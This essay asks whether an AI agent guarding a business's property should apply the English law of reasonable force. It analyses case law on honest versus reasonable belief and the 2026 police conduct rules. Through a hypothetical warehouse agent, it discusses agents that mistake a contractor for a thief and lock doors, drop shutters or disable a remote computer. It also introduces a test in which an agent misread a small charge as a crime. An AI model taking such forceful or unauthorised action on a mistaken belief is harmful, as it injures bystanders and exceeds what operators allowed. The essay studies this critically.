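# Should an AI agent protecting its operator's property follow the English law of reasonable force?

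## The question and the English law it borrows from

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that acts through software or machines on someone's behalf, with little step-by-step supervision. A business that gives an agent control of its accounts, cameras, doors and networks faces an old problem of private security, which is that someone who looks like a thief may turn up when no human is watching. The agent then needs a force-limiting standard, meaning a rule that sets when it may act against that person or their property, and how strongly.

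One candidate is the English law of reasonable force, the rules by which criminal courts in England and Wales decide whether someone who used force to protect people or property committed a crime. The law is short, courts have applied it to shopkeepers and taxi drivers as well as frightened householders, and it sets out how to treat defenders who turn out to have been wrong. Its drawback is that the defendants in the case law are all human, and nobody can put software on trial. If an agent hurts someone, any prosecution will be of a person or a company. The operator, meaning the person or business that deploys the agent and whose assets it protects, therefore faces a design question about whether to build the English tests into the agent's instructions. The agent would have to apply those tests before the event, probably within seconds, whereas a jury applies them months afterwards.

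Suppose a wholesaler leaves an AI agent in charge of its warehouse and accounts overnight. At 2 a.m. a camera shows a person in the loading bay. At about the same time, an account the agent does not recognise begins copying customer records. The agent wrongly concludes that thieves are at work. The person is a contractor and the account belongs to an auditor, but nobody told the agent to expect either. It can record what is happening, alert the owner, call the police, lock the doors, freeze the account, or disable the remote machine that is receiving the records. These are all protective actions, a term that covers anything an agent does to stop or limit a perceived threat to its operator's assets, from sending an alert to using force.

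The example involves a mistake because the choice of standard matters most when the agent is wrong. If a real burglar is in the bay, the argument is mostly about how much force is too much. When the agent mistakes a contractor for a burglar, someone also has to decide who bears the consequences of the error, which the contractor has done nothing to deserve.

### Where the law comes from

The oldest source is the common law, which judges have built up case by case. In *R v Martin* (2001, available on BAILII), the Court of Appeal said that a defendant may use reasonable force to protect his property, just as he may to protect himself or people in his care. Once he raises self-defence, the prosecution must make the jury sure that he was not acting in self-defence.

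This rule also applies outside the home. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1983)*, a man had made ten petrol bombs to defend his shop during the Toxteth riots in Liverpool. The Court of Appeal held that he could plead a lawful purpose if he meant to protect himself, his family or his property by means he believed reasonably necessary to meet the attack. The case is relevant to agents because the shopkeeper prepared in advance, much as an operator does when it writes an agent's instructions.

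Parliament added a statutory defence in section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, which is still in force. A person may use "such force as is reasonable in the circumstances" to prevent crime, or to make or assist a lawful arrest. Stealing and breaking things are crimes, so section 3 and the common law often cover the same facts, and Baskind (2022) notes in *Law Relating to Self Defence* that a defendant may rely on both. However, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, advises prosecutors in *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime* that section 3 gives no defence for repelling trespassers by force unless they are involved in some criminal conduct. Section 3 is therefore relevant if the agent believes that the person in the loading bay has come to steal, but if it believes only that he has no business being there, the operator can rely only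 on the common law. The operator is also limited to the common law when a nine-year-old is taking stock, because a child below the age of criminal responsibility commits no crime.

Section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 creates no right to use force. The government's explanatory notes call it a "gloss" on the existing law and say it does not change the test. Lord Justice Hughes took the same view in *R v Keane* (2010), and Baskind quotes a law professor, Michael Allen, who thought the whole section pointless for that reason. It is more useful to someone writing rules for a machine, because it sets out in numbered clauses law that is otherwise scattered across decades of judgments. The 2008 text did not mention property, but Parliament added the common law defence of property in an amendment that took effect in May 2013. Section 76 now applies to that defence, common law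 self-defence and section 3.

Most of what an agent's designer would want to borrow is in subsections (3), (4) and (6). Under subsection (3), a court decides whether the degree of force was reasonable in the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. If he believed the man in front of him was holding a knife, the jury has to judge his use of force as if there had been a knife.

Subsection (4) deals with bad beliefs. The jury may treat the unreasonableness of a belief as evidence that the defendant never really held it. Once they accept that he did hold it, he can rely on it even if it was mistaken, and even if the mistake was an unreasonable one to make. (Mistakes that come from voluntary intoxication are the exception. An agent has no obvious counterpart to that, unless one counts an operator who knowingly runs it on broken sensors.)

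Under subsection (6), force cannot count as reasonable if it was disproportionate in the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. The limit is higher for householders defending people in a dwelling. That exception would not apply to a warehouse, which is not a dwelling, and according to the CPS guidance it does not cover the protection of property.

Subsection (7) softens this a little. It requires a jury to bear in mind that a defender may not be able to "weigh to a nicety" how much force he needs, and to treat evidence that he did only what he honestly and instinctively thought necessary as strong evidence that he acted reasonably. Those allowances suit a startled person, but the wholesaler's agent is probably more like a night guard. The CPS tells prosecutors to take special care with guards and others whose jobs sometimes require them to enter confrontations.

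### Trigger and response

The English test has two parts, the trigger and the response. The trigger concerns what the defender believed was happening, including whether he believed he needed to use force at all. An honest belief is enough, meaning one he actually held, with or without good grounds. The response concerns whether the force he used was reasonable, given the facts on which the court must judge him.

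*R v Faraj* (2007) applies this structure to property, on facts uncomfortably close to the loading bay. According to the Law Gazette's *Human Rights* digest, an engineer had gone to Shwan Faraj's house to repair a time switch. The engineer alleged that Faraj armed himself with a knife and forced him to sit in a corner. Faraj said he had taken the man for a burglar but had never detained him. The trial judge told the jury that if they found that Faraj had restrained the engineer, they could consider whether he was exercising a right to arrest or a right to detain in defence of his property. She did not tell them how to treat a mistaken belief. The jury convicted Faraj of false imprisonment, and the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal.

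The trial judge had treated two defences as one, and the appeal judges separated them. Lawful arrest requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, but defence of property does not. If Faraj in fact believed that the engineer was a burglar, the jury had to judge him as if that were true, however unreasonable the belief. For the defence to succeed, he also had to believe honestly that he needed to detain the man, and he had to do it in a reasonable way. Holding a stranger long enough to establish who he was would very probably have been reasonable. Whether it was reasonable to use a knife to do so was for a jury to decide.

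The legal database vLex lists *R v Morris (Denton)* (2010) among the cases that cite the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Faraj (Shwan)* (2007). In *Morris*, Lord Justice Pitchford relied on *Faraj* for the proposition that the two-stage test for self-defence applies equally to the defence of property.

A defender who honestly believed force was necessary can still be convicted if the force used was unreasonable. In *R v Yaman* (2012), the Court of Appeal cited *Faraj* for the rule on honest belief but upheld a conviction for wounding with intent. The trial judge had misdirected the jury. However, *R v Tolga Yaman* (2012), a note by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA), records that the appeal judges thought any jury would inevitably have found that using a hammer was more force than was reasonable.

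The defender also cannot set his own standard of reasonableness. *R v Scarlett* (1993) had seemed to allow this, but the Court of Appeal rejected the idea in *Regina v Owino*, a 1996 appeal by a man convicted of assaulting his wife. He argued that the jury should have measured reasonable force by his own view of it. The court held that the jury must take the facts as the defendant believed them to be, but decides for itself how much force those facts would have justified. An agent that followed this law could not justify locking the doors by reporting that it had scored the measure as proportionate.

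In English criminal law, a defender's belief about the facts need only be honest, and the test of reasonableness applies to the force used in response. The common summary that the defender needs an "honest but objectively reasonable belief" is therefore wrong for criminal cases. The mistake is easy to make because related rules do require reasonable grounds. A civil court hearing a claim for damages requires a mistaken belief to be reasonable as well as honest, and so, in effect, does the law of arrest. Honest belief and reasonable grounds also appear together in one sentence of the law report reproduced in Inner Temple Library's *Regina v Morris (Daryl)* (2013). The LCCSA's *R v Daryl Howard Morris* (2013) describes how the defendant, a taxi driver, drove onto a pavement and injured a passenger, in a case where the jury could have found that he was trying to stop people from making off without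 paying. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have focused first on what he honestly believed the facts to be, and only then used that conclusion to decide whether he had reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence and whether his force was reasonable.

The difference would matter a good deal at the warehouse. A reasonable belief is one that the defender actually holds and that a reasonable person could have formed on the same information. Suppose the contractor's visit was in the maintenance calendar, and the agent could see the entry but gave it no weight. Under the criminal trigger, its belief that he was a burglar would still count, and only its response would be in dispute. Locking the man in for ten minutes while somebody checked his name might be reasonable, but bringing the shutter down on his foot would not be. Under a test of reasonable belief, the agent's defence could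 fail because it ignored the calendar entry, however mild its response.

### People, things and computers

Section 76 concerns only force against a person. The agent's options run wider than that, and other statutes govern the rest. (The CPS guidance is a little misleading here. Its introduction assigns the defence of property to the Criminal Damage Act 1971, although section 76 has expressly listed a common law defence of property since 2013.)

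If the shutter comes down on the contractor's van and damages it, the relevant defence is in section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971. A person has a lawful excuse for damaging someone else's property if he did it to protect property, and if he believed at the time that the property needed immediate protection and that his means were reasonable in all the circumstances. Those beliefs need not be justified, as long as he honestly held them.

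This test is easier to meet than the one in section 76, because the defendant's own belief that his means were reasonable is enough. The judgment in *Unsworth v DPP*, as published by vLex, describes this part of section 5 as "exclusively a test of the defendant's belief". Since *R v Hunt* (1977), however, courts have judged objectively whether the defendant acted in order to protect property at all. On paper, then, English criminal law is more forgiving of a mistaken defender who wrecks a van than of one who bruises its driver. That is a sensible enough ranking of harms, but if an agent followed the same rule, its own estimate of what is reasonable would be almost the only limit on what it did to other people's goods.

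"Property" in the 1971 Act means tangible property, so section 5 does not cover action to protect electronic records such as the customer database. Changing the contents of a computer is not criminal damage either, unless it impairs the machine's physical condition. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers that kind of interference. Under section 3, a person commits an offence by doing something to a computer that they know is unauthorised, if they intend to impair its operation or are reckless as to whether they will. Temporary impairment is enough, and the section contains no exception for people protecting their own property.

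*Blake v DPP* (1993) makes it doubtful that an operator could rely on the 1967 Act by describing the disabling of a thief's machine as force in the prevention of crime. A vicar protesting against the use of force in Iraq had written a Biblical quotation in marker pen on a concrete pillar beside the Houses of Parliament, and the Divisional Court held that this was too slight to be "force" within section 3. Baskind finds the implication odd, since a more violent act might then have an excuse that a milder one lacks, and asks whether the result would have been different if the vicar had used a chisel. According to Baskind, no such case has settled the point. A command sent over a network seems even less like force than writing with a pen.

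For the warehouse, with two variations involving the shutter, the position is roughly this:

| What the agent does | What it affects | Law that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Records, alerts the owner, calls the police | Nobody's body, liberty, goods or computer | No rule on force applies, so the operator needs no defence |
| Locks the doors with the contractor inside | The contractor's liberty | Common law defence of property, as in *Faraj*; section 3 of the 1967 Act if the agent believes that a crime is under way |
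| Lowers the shutter on the contractor | The contractor's body | The same defences, with section 76 |
| Lowers the shutter on the contractor's van | Goods | Section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971 |
| Freezes the unknown account | The operator's own system | Ordinarily no offence, because the operator controls who may use the system |
| Disables the remote machine | Someone else's computer | Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 |

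Four of the agent's six original options need no defence of reasonable force, and they also do the least harm to the contractor and the auditor. Disabling the remote machine falls largely outside the law of reasonable force. The remaining option is to lock the doors remotely, and it is uncertain whether that counts as "force" under section 76, although the judges in *Faraj* applied the same two questions to a detention.

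### Does the chance to call the police end the defence?

Another common summary is that the defence is "normally lost" where the threat is not immediate and the defender could have called the police or gone to court instead. This simplifies several different rules. If it were the actual rule, an agent's standard could be stated in about one line, because an agent with a working connection can always call the police.

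Section 76 contains no such condition. Under subsection (6A), the defender has no duty to retreat, but the possibility of retreat is a factor for the jury to weigh. A jury could presumably treat an unmade telephone call in the same way, as bearing on whether he needed to use force at all. Prosecutors and police chiefs advise householders, in the CPS's *Joint Public Statement from the Crown Prosecution Service*, that "wherever possible you should call the police", but a householder who ignores the advice does not forfeit the defence. The rule for arrest is stricter, and the CPS guidance explains that a private person may arrest someone only if it is not reasonably practicable for a constable to do it.

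The law is even more lenient about damage to property. In *Chamberlain v Lindon* (1998), a man demolished a wall to protect his right of way, partly to avoid litigation. He had waited nine months, so he almost certainly had time to go to court. The court still accepted his defence under section 5, because he honestly believed that demolishing the wall was a reasonable way to protect his property.

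The strictest language comes from cases on self-help, which means enforcing one's own rights without going to the police or a court, for example by removing a trespasser. In one of these, the Court of Appeal's *Burns, R. v Paul* (2010), the judges distinguished self-help from defending property against the threat of damage. An agent that locks the loading bay could be doing either, depending on whether it believes the man inside is about to take something or only that he ought not to be there.

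## Police shootings and the choice between honest and reasonable belief

The rule that an unreasonable mistake can still excuse a defender dates from the early 1980s. Gladstone Williams was on a bus when he saw a man dragging a youth along the street and hitting him, and he got off to intervene. The man had just seen the youth rob a woman and was trying to hold on to him. He falsely told Williams that he was a police officer, and had no warrant card to show when Williams asked for one. They struggled, and Williams punched him in the face.

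The trial judge told the jury that the mistake could help Williams only if he had reasonable grounds for it. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1984), the Court of Appeal held that this was wrong and quashed his conviction for assault. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, said that a jury must judge such a defendant "against the mistaken facts as he believes them to be". In *R (on the application of Officer W80) v Director General* (2023), a later case about a police shooting, the UK Supreme Court quoted that passage and traced the reasoning behind it.

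Much of the reasoning comes from *Beckford v The Queen* (1988), an appeal to the Privy Council by a Jamaican police officer convicted of murder after he shot a man dead. Lord Griffiths explained why an honest belief should be enough, even without reasonable grounds. A crime of violence requires an intention to use force unlawfully, and he said the belief "negatives the intent to act unlawfully". Someone who uses reasonable force to stop what he believes is an attack intends to act lawfully, however poor his grounds for that belief.

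He took that step from *R v Morgan* (1976), in which the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a man who genuinely believed a woman was consenting was not guilty of rape, however bad his reasons. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 changed that rule for rape, and a belief in consent must now be reasonable. Parliament kept the rule for self-defence, however, and wrote it into section 76. The argument from intent is therefore less logically necessary than it looks, because lawmakers can decide for each offence whether a careless mistake should excuse the defendant.

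Palmer and Steele, in *Police Shootings and the Role of Tort*, note an intense debate over whether the rule protects the right to life enough. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the rule in 2016, in a case about Jean Charles de Menezes, whom police shot on the London Underground after mistaking him for a terrorist. But the court decided only that English law met a minimum standard, not that every institution judging a use of force had to adopt the same test.

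### James Ashley and the three tests

At about 4.20 a.m. on 15 January 1998, armed police broke into a flat in Hastings during an investigation into drug trafficking and a stabbing. James Ashley had been asleep, but he was out of bed, naked and unarmed in the dark, by the time PC Christopher Sherwood came into the bedroom with his handgun aimed and his finger on the trigger. Within seconds, Sherwood shot him in the neck and killed him.

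Sherwood stood trial for murder, and in May 2001 the judge directed the jury to acquit him because there was no evidence to disprove self-defence. Ashley's father and son then sued the Chief Constable of Sussex, who was legally responsible for his officer's actions. The Chief Constable admitted false imprisonment and negligence in planning the raid, and accepted that he must pay for the damage caused by the shooting. He denied battery, the civil wrong of applying force to someone unlawfully. When the case reached the House of Lords in *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the family had almost no more money to gain, but they wanted a court to decide whether the shooting had been lawful.

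Lord Scott set out three tests that a civil court might apply to a defender who was wrong about the danger:

- **Honest belief.** The court applies the criminal rule.
- **Reasonable belief.** The defender can rely on an honest mistake only if it was a reasonable one to make.
- **Actual danger.** The defence is available only if there really was an imminent risk of attack.

The Chief Constable argued for honest belief, so that civil and criminal courts would apply the same test. All five judges rejected this. Lord Scott explained that a criminal court decides whether to punish someone, and people should generally not be punished for an honest mistake. A civil court has to settle a conflict between two people's rights, in this case one man's right not to be shot and another's right to protect himself. He said that letting an unreasonable mistake defeat the first man's right would be "a wholly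 unacceptable striking of the balance". *A Policeman, a Gun, and a Fatal Mistake* (Fordham, 2009) also quotes his remark that it would be "a travesty for the victim" to hear that such an attack was lawful.

The judges settled on reasonable belief, though some were tempted by a stricter test. Lord Scott thought there was a good deal to be said for requiring actual danger, since he could not see why one person's mistake, even a reasonable one, should remove another's right not to suffer violence. Lord Rodger and Lord Neuberger left the possibility open, while Lord Bingham and Lord Carswell saw no reason to change the law. The family's lawyers had not pressed the point, so the court did not decide it. Fordham has some sympathy for the actual-danger test but admits the case for it is not conclusive, because the law already protects a police officer who arrests the wrong person by reasonable mistake.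 She also mentions a more lenient test the judges could have considered, under which the defence would fail only if the defender had been reckless.

Criminal and civil courts also differ over who has the burden of proof. The prosecution must disprove self-defence in a criminal trial, which is why Sherwood's trial ended when it did, but the defendant must prove it in a civil claim. The first judge to hear the Ashleys' claim put the burden on the family and dismissed the battery claim as hopeless, and the Court of Appeal reversed her decision in 2006.

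This second difference would matter to the contractor in the wholesaler's loading bay at least as much as the first. He can show that the shutter hit him, but he can't know what the agent took him for or what information it had, because the operator holds the logs. If he had to disprove the agent's belief, he would usually lose for lack of evidence.

### Jermaine Baker and the three courts

Police misconduct hearings fall between the two kinds of court. They can end a career, but they cannot imprison anyone and do not award compensation. It took a second fatal shooting and almost eight years to establish which test applied to them.

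In December 2015 the police had intelligence that a group of men planned to free Izzet Eren, who was awaiting sentence for firearms offences, from a prison van on its way to Wood Green Crown Court in London. Commanders told the firearms officers that the men had guns. The officers found them in a parked Audi with steamed-up windows. An officer known as W80 opened the front passenger door and saw Jermaine Baker in the seat. W80 said that Baker ignored an order to put his hands on the dashboard and moved them quickly towards a bag on his chest. W80 believed that Baker was reaching for a gun, and fired once, killing him. There was no gun in the bag, but there was an imitation gun in the back of the car.

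Prosecutors decided not to charge W80. The police watchdog, now the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), accepted that his belief was honest but thought a disciplinary panel could find it unreasonable. Some officers had told Baker to put his hands up, and the wound to his wrist suggested that his palm was facing the windscreen at about neck height. W80 had also fired almost as soon as the door was open. This evidence would justify a hearing under the civil test but not under the criminal test, because nobody disputed that W80's belief was honest.

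The regulations then in force allowed officers to use force only to the extent that it was "necessary, proportionate and reasonable in all the circumstances". In 2019 the Divisional Court interpreted this wording as the criminal test, mainly because a police code of ethics referred to an officer's "honestly held belief". In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that neither test applied and that a panel should follow the wording itself. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the civil test applied.

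The justices' criticism of the Court of Appeal is probably the most useful part of the case for anyone writing instructions for an agent, because a careful designer might choose the same wording that the justices criticised. That wording cannot settle a case where the officer was mistaken about the facts, because a panel must first decide whether to judge necessity by what he believed or by what was true. If he shot a man he thought was reaching for a gun, but the man had nothing in his bag, the shot may have been necessary on the facts he believed but was not on the actual facts.

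An agent given that instruction would have the same problem, because its operator would not have chosen a rule for mistakes. Perhaps nobody would notice until something went wrong. The agent could only apply the instruction to what it believed was in the loading bay at 2 a.m., but the contractor's lawyer would later apply it to what was really there.

The Supreme Court gave several reasons for choosing the civil test. One was that until 2008 the regulations had forbidden officers to "knowingly" use more force than was reasonable, and "knowingly" was removed that year. Another was the purpose of police discipline. A 2005 review by William Taylor, a former police commissioner, had recommended moving away from something like a court martial towards ordinary employment practice, with more emphasis on learning. The justices reasoned that if an honest belief were enough to clear an officer, a panel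 could never examine an honest but unreasonable mistake, so neither the officer nor the force would learn from the process. A finding could lead to retraining or a move to other work. The justices also thought the public would have more confidence in a system that could deal with such mistakes.

They then said that a panel must judge an officer on what he knew at the time, even if his information was wrong. He may rely on properly communicated intelligence unless he has some reason to doubt it. Mr Justice Eady had taken a similar view in the High Court in *Ashley & Anor v Sussex Police* (2008), where he said that the trial of the claim would have to consider Sherwood's belief in the light of his briefing, whether or not that briefing was accurate.

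Fordham would have decided this differently. She thinks a defender should be able to rely only on things the victim was responsible for. A defender who has heard bad information can at least decide whether to act on it, whereas the victim has no control over the situation.

W80 lost his appeal, and the stricter civil test exposed him to a misconduct hearing. A public inquiry had already found in 2022 that he killed Baker lawfully. The misconduct panel heard the evidence against him but dismissed the allegation in October 2025, nearly ten years after the shooting and while the civil test was still in force, according to the IOPC's *Disciplinary panel finds Met officer who shot Jermaine Baker has no case* (2025).

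### The review and the 2026 regulations

By then the government was preparing to change the test. In October 2024 a jury had acquitted a police marksman, Sergeant Martyn Blake, of murdering Chris Kaba, and ministers asked Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired appeal judge, and Tim Godwin, a former senior police officer, to review the rules. In *Recommendations by Tim Godwin and Adrian Fulford to the Lord Chancellor* (2025), the two reviewers found a "compelling case" for returning misconduct hearings to the criminal test.

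Their main concern was the effect on officers. Firearms officers in England and Wales are volunteers. An officer who shoots somebody can face a criminal trial, a misconduct hearing and an inquest, which may apply different tests and reach seemingly inconsistent results. Two officers who shot and wounded a robber in 2018 waited almost four years for prosecutors to drop the charges, and a misconduct panel did not clear them until May 2024. The review concluded that the prospect of these proceedings had seriously damaged morale.

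The best-known figure in the review came from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which reported a loss of 583 armed officers, or 8.8%, since April 2019. The Supreme Court's 2023 judgment cannot have caused a decline that began in 2019, though W80's case was already in the courts by then and officers may well have been following it. Godwin and Fulford called the rulings only part of "a complex picture", though probably a significant part. They also wrote that statistics had influenced their conclusions much less than they had expected. They were mostly choosing between competing arguments about policy.

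Opponents of the civil test had a better answer on learning, because a force can retrain an officer, take away his firearms duties or change its guidance without finding him guilty of anything. In 2023/24, 43% of the "conduct matter" allegations that forces finalised ended in some form of learning rather than a sanction. The inquiry into Baker's death cleared W80, but its recommendations still helped change national guidance on armed policing. Some of those consulted thought the civil test even delayed learning, because an officer who might once have gone straight into a discussion of his mistake now faced a formal investigation.

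Inquest, a charity that works with families after deaths involving the state, and StopWatch, which campaigns on police powers, objected that shootings are a tiny fraction of police uses of force, so a rule designed around marksmen would also govern many ordinary arrests. Inquest was especially worried about discrimination. An officer might honestly see a Black man as more dangerous than a white man behaving the same way, and under the criminal test the prejudice behind that belief would not be directly relevant. The IOPC warned that an officer could repeatedly use force on the basis of unreasonable beliefs and stay in the job. It also pointed out that only two of the last ten completed investigations into fatal police shootings had treated an officer as a suspect for misconduct over the use of force, which suggests that the risk to any one officer was lower than many officers feared.

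Godwin and Fulford replied that panels, like juries, can treat an unreasonable belief as a sign that the officer never held it. Given officers' training on stereotyping, a panel would probably disbelieve one who relied on a mistake based on a stereotype, and the force could also charge him separately with discrimination. This is a fair answer where an officer is lying about what he thought, but it is weaker where he is sincere and prejudiced, the case Inquest had raised, because the force would then have to rely mainly on the discrimination charge.

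Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a Lords amendment from January 2026 that would have kept the civil test by writing the reasonable-mistake rule into the conduct regulations. The government instead brought in regulations, in force since 30 June 2026, under which officers "only use force when they honestly believe this to be necessary". A second sentence requires the force to be necessary, proportionate and reasonable, but does not specify which facts to judge this on. The IOPC's *Policy on applying the amended use of force standard of professional behaviour* (2026) fills this gap by instructing its staff to consider the circumstances as the officer honestly believed them to be.

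The old test still formally applies to allegations that came to the authorities' attention before that date. But the IOPC decided not to pursue officers who had failed only the civil test, except in exceptional cases. Otherwise a panel might dismiss an officer for conduct that would no longer be misconduct if he repeated it on the day of the hearing. When the IOPC (2026) announced this on 8 July, it had not yet decided whether the policy should end the misconduct case over Kaba's death.

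The change concerns mistaken beliefs. As the law firm Weightmans points out in *Police misconduct and use of force*, it does not alter the standard of proof, and panels still decide on the balance of probabilities. Some accounts have confused the two. The Hertfordshire Police Federation told officers in *Change to use of force threshold welcomed by Fed branch* (2025) that the threshold would rise to "beyond reasonable doubt". This may be partly because Godwin and Fulford also recommended the criminal standard of proof for findings of unlawful killing at inquests. The summary page for the IOPC's *Policy on amended use of force in transitional cases* (2026) describes the change of tests the wrong way round.

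| Where the issue arises | Can an honest but unreasonable mistake excuse? | How the decision-maker treats proof |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Yes | The prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt |
| Civil claim for battery | No | The defendant must prove self-defence on the balance of probabilities |
| Police misconduct case, allegation known before 30 June 2026 | No, although the IOPC will normally drop the case | Balance of probabilities |
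| Police misconduct case, allegation first known on or after that date | Yes | Balance of probabilities |

### Which of these reasons apply to an agent?

None of these judges or reviewers was writing about software, so applying their reasons to an agent is an inference. Some of the reasons fit much better than others.

Lord Scott's main ground for the honest-belief rule in criminal law was blame. A conviction can take away a person's liberty and good name, and it seems wrong to do that for an honest mistake. The wholesaler's agent has neither to lose. The criminal rule still protects the people around it when they make their own decisions. If a night manager sees the agent's alert, wrongly believes that the contractor is a burglar and lowers the shutter herself, a criminal court will judge her on what she honestly believed. But her excuse is no reason to build the same leniency into the agent.

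Fear also gives less reason to excuse an agent's unreasonable mistakes than a person's. Palmer and Steele quote Lord Diplock's warning that a man deciding whether to shoot has only a second or two, "under all the stresses to which he was exposed". An agent has no adrenaline, though it may be short of time and information. The reasonable-belief test already allows for both, because whether a belief is reasonable depends on what the defender knew at the moment of acting. The agent's designers can also decide weeks in advance how it should respond to a stranger in the loading bay.

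The argument about recruitment also applies poorly to AI agents. An agent cannot hand in its gun as a police officer can, so the closest counterpart is an operator who refuses to deploy an agent, or disables its stronger measures, for fear of being held liable for its mistakes. Reluctance among armed police is dangerous because there may be nobody else to send, but a wholesaler who disables the automatic shutter still has an agent that can call the police.

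The honest-belief test has a further problem with software that arises less sharply, if at all, with people. In human cases the test is limited by the power to disbelieve an odd story, which Godwin and Fulford relied on when they answered Inquest. That safeguard works because people lie about what they thought, and an absurd belief is a sign of a lie. It is weaker for software, where an absurd belief is more likely to be a sign of a fault. If the agent's records show that it classified the contractor as an armed gang before it locked the doors, an investigator may have every reason to accept that the classification was real, and the agent's excuse would be stronger the worse the fault was.

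The same goes for prejudice. Suppose the agent's camera software flags Black visitors as intruders more often than white ones. A court might doubt a police officer's sincerity if his diversity training made his account implausible, but it couldn't test the software's classification this way. Under an honest-belief standard, the classification would count as the agent's belief, and any remedy would have to come from another rule.

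An operator also has more control over the quality of its agent's beliefs than any employer has over an officer's. It chooses the cameras, decides whether to connect the maintenance calendar, and sets how certain the agent must be before it acts. An honest-belief standard would give the operator little reason to spend money on any of these, because a poorly informed agent would make more mistakes but have an excuse for each one.

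The argument from the victim's rights applies fully to the contractor, because a steel shutter hurts him just as much whether a frightened guard or a program lowers it. If anything, his claim is stronger than Ashley's. Lord Scott was weighing the victim's safety against that of a man who thought he was about to die, while the contractor's safety is weighed only against the wholesaler's stock. An operator is also in much the same position as the defendant in *Ashley*, the Chief Constable, who had not fired the gun but had to answer for the officer who had. If the wholesaler employed a human guard who injured the contractor through an unreasonable mistake, the business could expect to pay, and it is hard to see why replacing the guard with software should change that.

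The argument from learning is harder to judge. An officer's mistake concerns that officer, or perhaps his training, but an agent's may recur in every building where the same software runs, so there is more to gain from finding it. Godwin and Fulford's reply applies here too, because a developer can correct a fault without anybody ruling that the agent acted unreasonably. But their reply depends on the police having a watchdog that can make recommendations, performance procedures, and a national college that rewrites the guidance. A wholesaler has none of these. If its standard treats every honest mistake as justified, the incident report may well stop at that finding, since nobody has to investigate further.

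All of this favours reasonable belief over honest belief as the trigger for an agent, but it leaves open the question of bad information. Under the Supreme Court's approach in W80's case, an agent that received a false burglary alert from a reputable alarm company would probably have a reasonable belief, and so would one that never saw the calendar because nobody had connected it. For the police, a separate claim could cover that kind of failure. Sherwood's belief may have been reasonable given his briefing, but the Chief Constable still had to pay for negligent planning. Palmer and Steele noticed that this could be awkward at trial, because the best way to defend the officer's belief might be to show how alarming and wrong the briefing had been. An operator would face the same difficulty. A reasonable-belief standard for the agent therefore needs a second rule requiring the operator to take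 care over what the agent is told and what it can look up.

The actual-danger test would avoid that complication, but it makes a poor instruction. An agent cannot ensure that it acts only when there really is a thief, because it has only its own estimate to go on. The test is quite workable as a rule for compensation, under which the operator would compensate anyone the agent injured by mistake, however understandable the mistake was. A business could sensibly use the reasonable-belief test to decide what its agent may do and the actual-danger test to decide when to compensate people.

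### Agents without intentions

The American law professors Ayres and Balkin make the most direct argument for objective standards in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They observe that many legal rules depend on what the person who caused harm intended, but AI agents, at least present ones, do not have intentions in the way that people do. Under such rules, people could avoid liability by using an AI agent. Ayres and Balkin propose holding the agent's behaviour to an objective standard, usually reasonableness, and making the people and companies behind it answer for any failure to meet it.

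Ayres and Balkin also consider why the law sometimes uses a more lenient, subjective test. They argue that the best reasons are to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people away from innocent or valuable conduct. Their examples come from American speech law, where a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, because a stricter rule would make people afraid to join in public debate. Ayres and Balkin conclude that the case for subjective tests does not extend to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and do not fear being sued.

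Ayres and Balkin apply the argument to defamation and copyright and do not discuss force, but it carries over fairly easily. Lord Griffiths justified the honest-belief rule on the ground that the defender's belief cancels an intent to act unlawfully. If an agent has no intent, there is nothing for the belief to cancel. Treating the agent as always innocent for that reason would produce the result that Ayres and Balkin want to prevent.

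The best reply disputes the premise that agents lack intentions. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the difficulty disappears once lawyers treat intent as a matter of function. Courts cannot see into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Courts could treat belief the same way. If the agent classified the contractor as a burglar and locked the doors because of that classification, then for legal purposes it believed that he was a burglar. The honest-belief test would then be usable and, given good enough logs, possibly easier to apply to agents than to people.

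That reply answers the claim that the test makes no sense for software, but it does less to show that anyone should want to use the test. Courts attribute intent to a corporation mainly to hold it responsible, and Gervais and Nay's approach would serve the same purpose for agents. The honest-belief rule instead excuses someone who would otherwise be guilty. Justifying that excuse requires an appeal to blame and fear, and a functional definition of belief supplies neither. Ayres and Balkin's second argument therefore stands even on this view of intent.

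Their own proposal leaves unclear what exactly has to be reasonable. Sometimes they treat the AI program like an employee, whose principal is liable for what it does, and insist that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. That leads to something like the civil test in *Ashley*, which would compare the agent's mistaken belief with what a reasonable person would have believed. Elsewhere they treat the program like a product. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, so the designer is liable only for negligence in designing and training the model.

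The two approaches can give different answers about the same shutter incident. Suppose the developer tested the agent thoroughly and the wholesaler connected every useful source of information. One night the agent still mistook a contractor for a burglar, though he wore a company jacket and was expected at that hour. No sensible guard would have made that mistake. If the agent is treated like an employee, the wholesaler has to pay. If it is treated like a product, the contractor may have no claim, because everyone who built and installed it took reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin's remark about substituting agents for humans supports making the wholesaler pay. So does Lord Scott's concern for the victim, since the contractor would have had a claim if a guard had made the same mistake.

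## AI agents that misread a threat

The contractor in the loading bay is fictional, but AI agents have already mistaken harmless events for crimes. The best-documented case concerns a two-dollar charge in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave when running businesses, built the test to find out whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could stay coherent through a long job made of easy steps.

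### A crime worth two dollars

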